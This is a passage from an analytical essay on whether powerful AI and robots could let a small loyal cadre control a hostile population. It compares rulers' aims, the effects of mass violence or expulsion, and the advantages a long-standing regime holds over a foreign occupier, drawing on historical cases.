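Powerful AI would give the associates a new reason to be afraid, because the ruler might eventually be able to replace them too. A general who sees this coming may want to remove the ruler while the soldiers are still human. Each remaining member would also matter more. Suppose ten people can each disable the machines on their own, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of turning against the ruler. The chance that at least one of them turns is about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent in a decade. Requiring two people to approve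 every important command would lower the risk of sabotage, but either of them could then block an order in an emergency.

On the other hand, ten people are easy to watch, and AI could read everything they write. Members who have taken part in massacres may also stay loyal because they would face trial under any successor. Dictators have kept small inner circles obedient for decades without AI.

Iran's security forces even held together without their leader. American and Israeli airstrikes in early 2026 killed both Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, yet the authorities were still hunting down protesters in October. This is evidence that a loyal organisation can survive the loss of its leaders, but this one was large, with deputies, rules for choosing a new leader and many people whose jobs depended on the state. A machine force that obeyed one man would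 have no obvious commander after his death. He could name a deputy whom the machines would also obey, but the deputy could then use them against him.

A split in the cadre would not necessarily free the residents, because the winning side could keep the machines and rule the population alone.

### What the ruler wants

Whether a ruler needs the residents depends on the ruler's aims. Governments funded by oil can often neglect their citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. Forethought expects that revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect. But in most places residents still grow the food, repair the pipes and drive the trucks, and machines cannot yet replace them.

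A small cadre is most likely to be enough for a ruler who wants only to prevent revolt, because he can let the schools close and leave the cellars flooded. His machines have to detect weapons and gatherings, cut communications when necessary and bring force to a few places quickly. Machines already do most of this fairly well. If the population is unarmed and frightened, a few enforcers per thousand residents might be enough. But the ruler cannot neglect everything, because people without wages or water have less to lose by joining the resistance. Once they have rifles and drones, the cadre needs far more people to respond.

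A ruler who wants taxes and output needs residents to work properly. In 1923, France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region to collect coal as reparations. Miners and railway staff refused to cooperate, and the occupiers had to bring in thousands of their own railway workers. The German government called off the resistance after about eight months because paying the strikers was ruining its currency. German occupiers did much better in France during the Second World War. By common estimates they took more than a third of the country's output in some years, but they relied on French officials, managers and workers to keep the economy running.

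AI would help this ruler catch people who work slowly. Software can count a warehouse worker's parcels and detect when the number falls. It is less able to judge whether a mechanic is stalling when he takes three days over a repair that might need three days. If a province has 400,000 workers and each does a tenth less than they could, the ruler loses as much as if 40,000 had stopped work, and he may have nobody he can clearly accuse.

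Robot workers would solve this problem, but a ruler with enough of them would no longer have an economic reason to keep the residents alive or let them stay. The fifth premise would then be true, and the residents would lose one of their main protections.

A ruler who wants willing obedience gains the least from machines. Arendt points out that a robber with a gun gets quicker obedience than any government, but nobody supports the robber. Cameras can confirm that a teacher gives the approved lesson and that the children recite it, but not whether anyone believes it. People who know they are being watched also pretend more convincingly, so the ruler may learn less about their opinions as surveillance improves.

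Time may do more than cameras to secure the ruler's control. Hume observed that people who at first obey a conqueror out of fear often come to see his family as their rightful rulers. An AI tutor that tells every child the same story for ten years might speed this up. But children would also hear their parents' versions, and the ruler would probably want teachers, youth leaders and local officials who seem to believe in the project, as Russia does in occupied Ukraine. If he succeeded, the population would no longer be hostile, and he could govern with an ordinary police force of two or three officers per thousand residents. Until then he would need more people than the other two rulers.

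### Rulers who kill or expel

Rulers who are willing to kill indiscriminately or drive residents out need less manpower. Much of the work in a hostile city is telling fighters from everyone else, and these rulers can skip most of it. They also have fewer people left to control. By the usual yardstick, expelling half a million of the province's residents would reduce the force needed from 20,000 to 10,000.

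These are among the gravest crimes in international law, and they do not always weaken a resistance. Research on indiscriminate violence is mixed. The political scientist Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks afterwards fell by about 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found the opposite in South Vietnam, where American bombing shifted hamlets towards communist Viet Cong control.

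The difference probably depends partly on whether residents have an alternative to submitting. If staying quiet does not keep people safe, joining an armed group that can protect them may be less dangerous than staying at home. A small, isolated population facing a much stronger army may give up. Iran's protesters had no army to join and no safe area in the country to flee to, which helps explain why shooting thousands of them emptied the streets.

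Killing or expelling residents also deprives the ruler of workers, taxpayers and informants. Hume assumed that a sensible prince would stop his subjects from emigrating, because otherwise he would have nobody left to rule. Expelled people may gather across the border and organise, so the ruler has to guard a line against them, as Israel does in Gaza. Other governments may impose sanctions, arm the resistance or invade.

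For these reasons, a ruler who wants the population's output can use little of this violence without losing it, and one who wants willing obedience would destroy that obedience. A ruler who only fears revolt loses much less. Robots would make it easier for him to choose massacre, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to take part, desert afterwards or tell a journalist.

### A regime and a foreign occupier

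A regime that has governed a country for decades starts with several advantages over a foreign army. Its agents speak the language and recognise local accents. AI translation makes up for part of the foreign army's disadvantage, but an interpreter's knowledge of who is related to whom is harder to replace.

The regime also has records of who lives where, who has served in the army and who owns which phone. An occupier may capture these records, but officials may have deleted them or taken them away, and after two years of war many of the addresses will be wrong. Russia has had to make residents register again to obtain passports. Because AI's usefulness depends on the records it can search, the same software would be more useful to a regime than to an occupier in the first year.

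Existing police and local allies matter even more. A regime already has police stations, informers and families who have done well under its rule, and these people may lose everything if it falls. In Iran, the Basij could send members who already knew their neighbourhoods. An occupier has to bring in its own people or recruit locals, whose neighbours may kill them as traitors. Police and local allies are probably the regime's largest advantage with 2026 machines, which still need people to maintain a presence.

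Supply lines favour the regime over an occupier in some ways. The regime's spare parts, fuel and repair workshops are inside the country, while an occupier may have to bring in supplies along roads that the resistance can attack. But an occupier can keep its data centres, drone pilots and factories at home, where the resistance may be unable to reach them. A regime's data centres and factories are among the people it is trying to control, unless a foreign ally supplies it.

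An occupier also depends less on the residents than a regime ruling its own people does. Its own citizens pay its taxes and build its drones, so it could let an occupied province's economy collapse and still pay its cadre. Most regimes would run out of money if they let their own economies collapse. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have relatives in the crowd, which makes them less likely to change sides.

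Each post that robots replaced would probably save an occupier more than it would save a regime, because an occupier has to rotate its soldiers and transport, feed and protect them far from home. An occupier can also leave, which a regime's leaders usually cannot do without losing power and perhaps their lives. Voters and soldiers' families have often pushed governments to withdraw after years of casualties. If robots suffered most of the losses, that pressure would be weaker, and an occupier might stay much longer in a place where it had no hope of winning the residents over.
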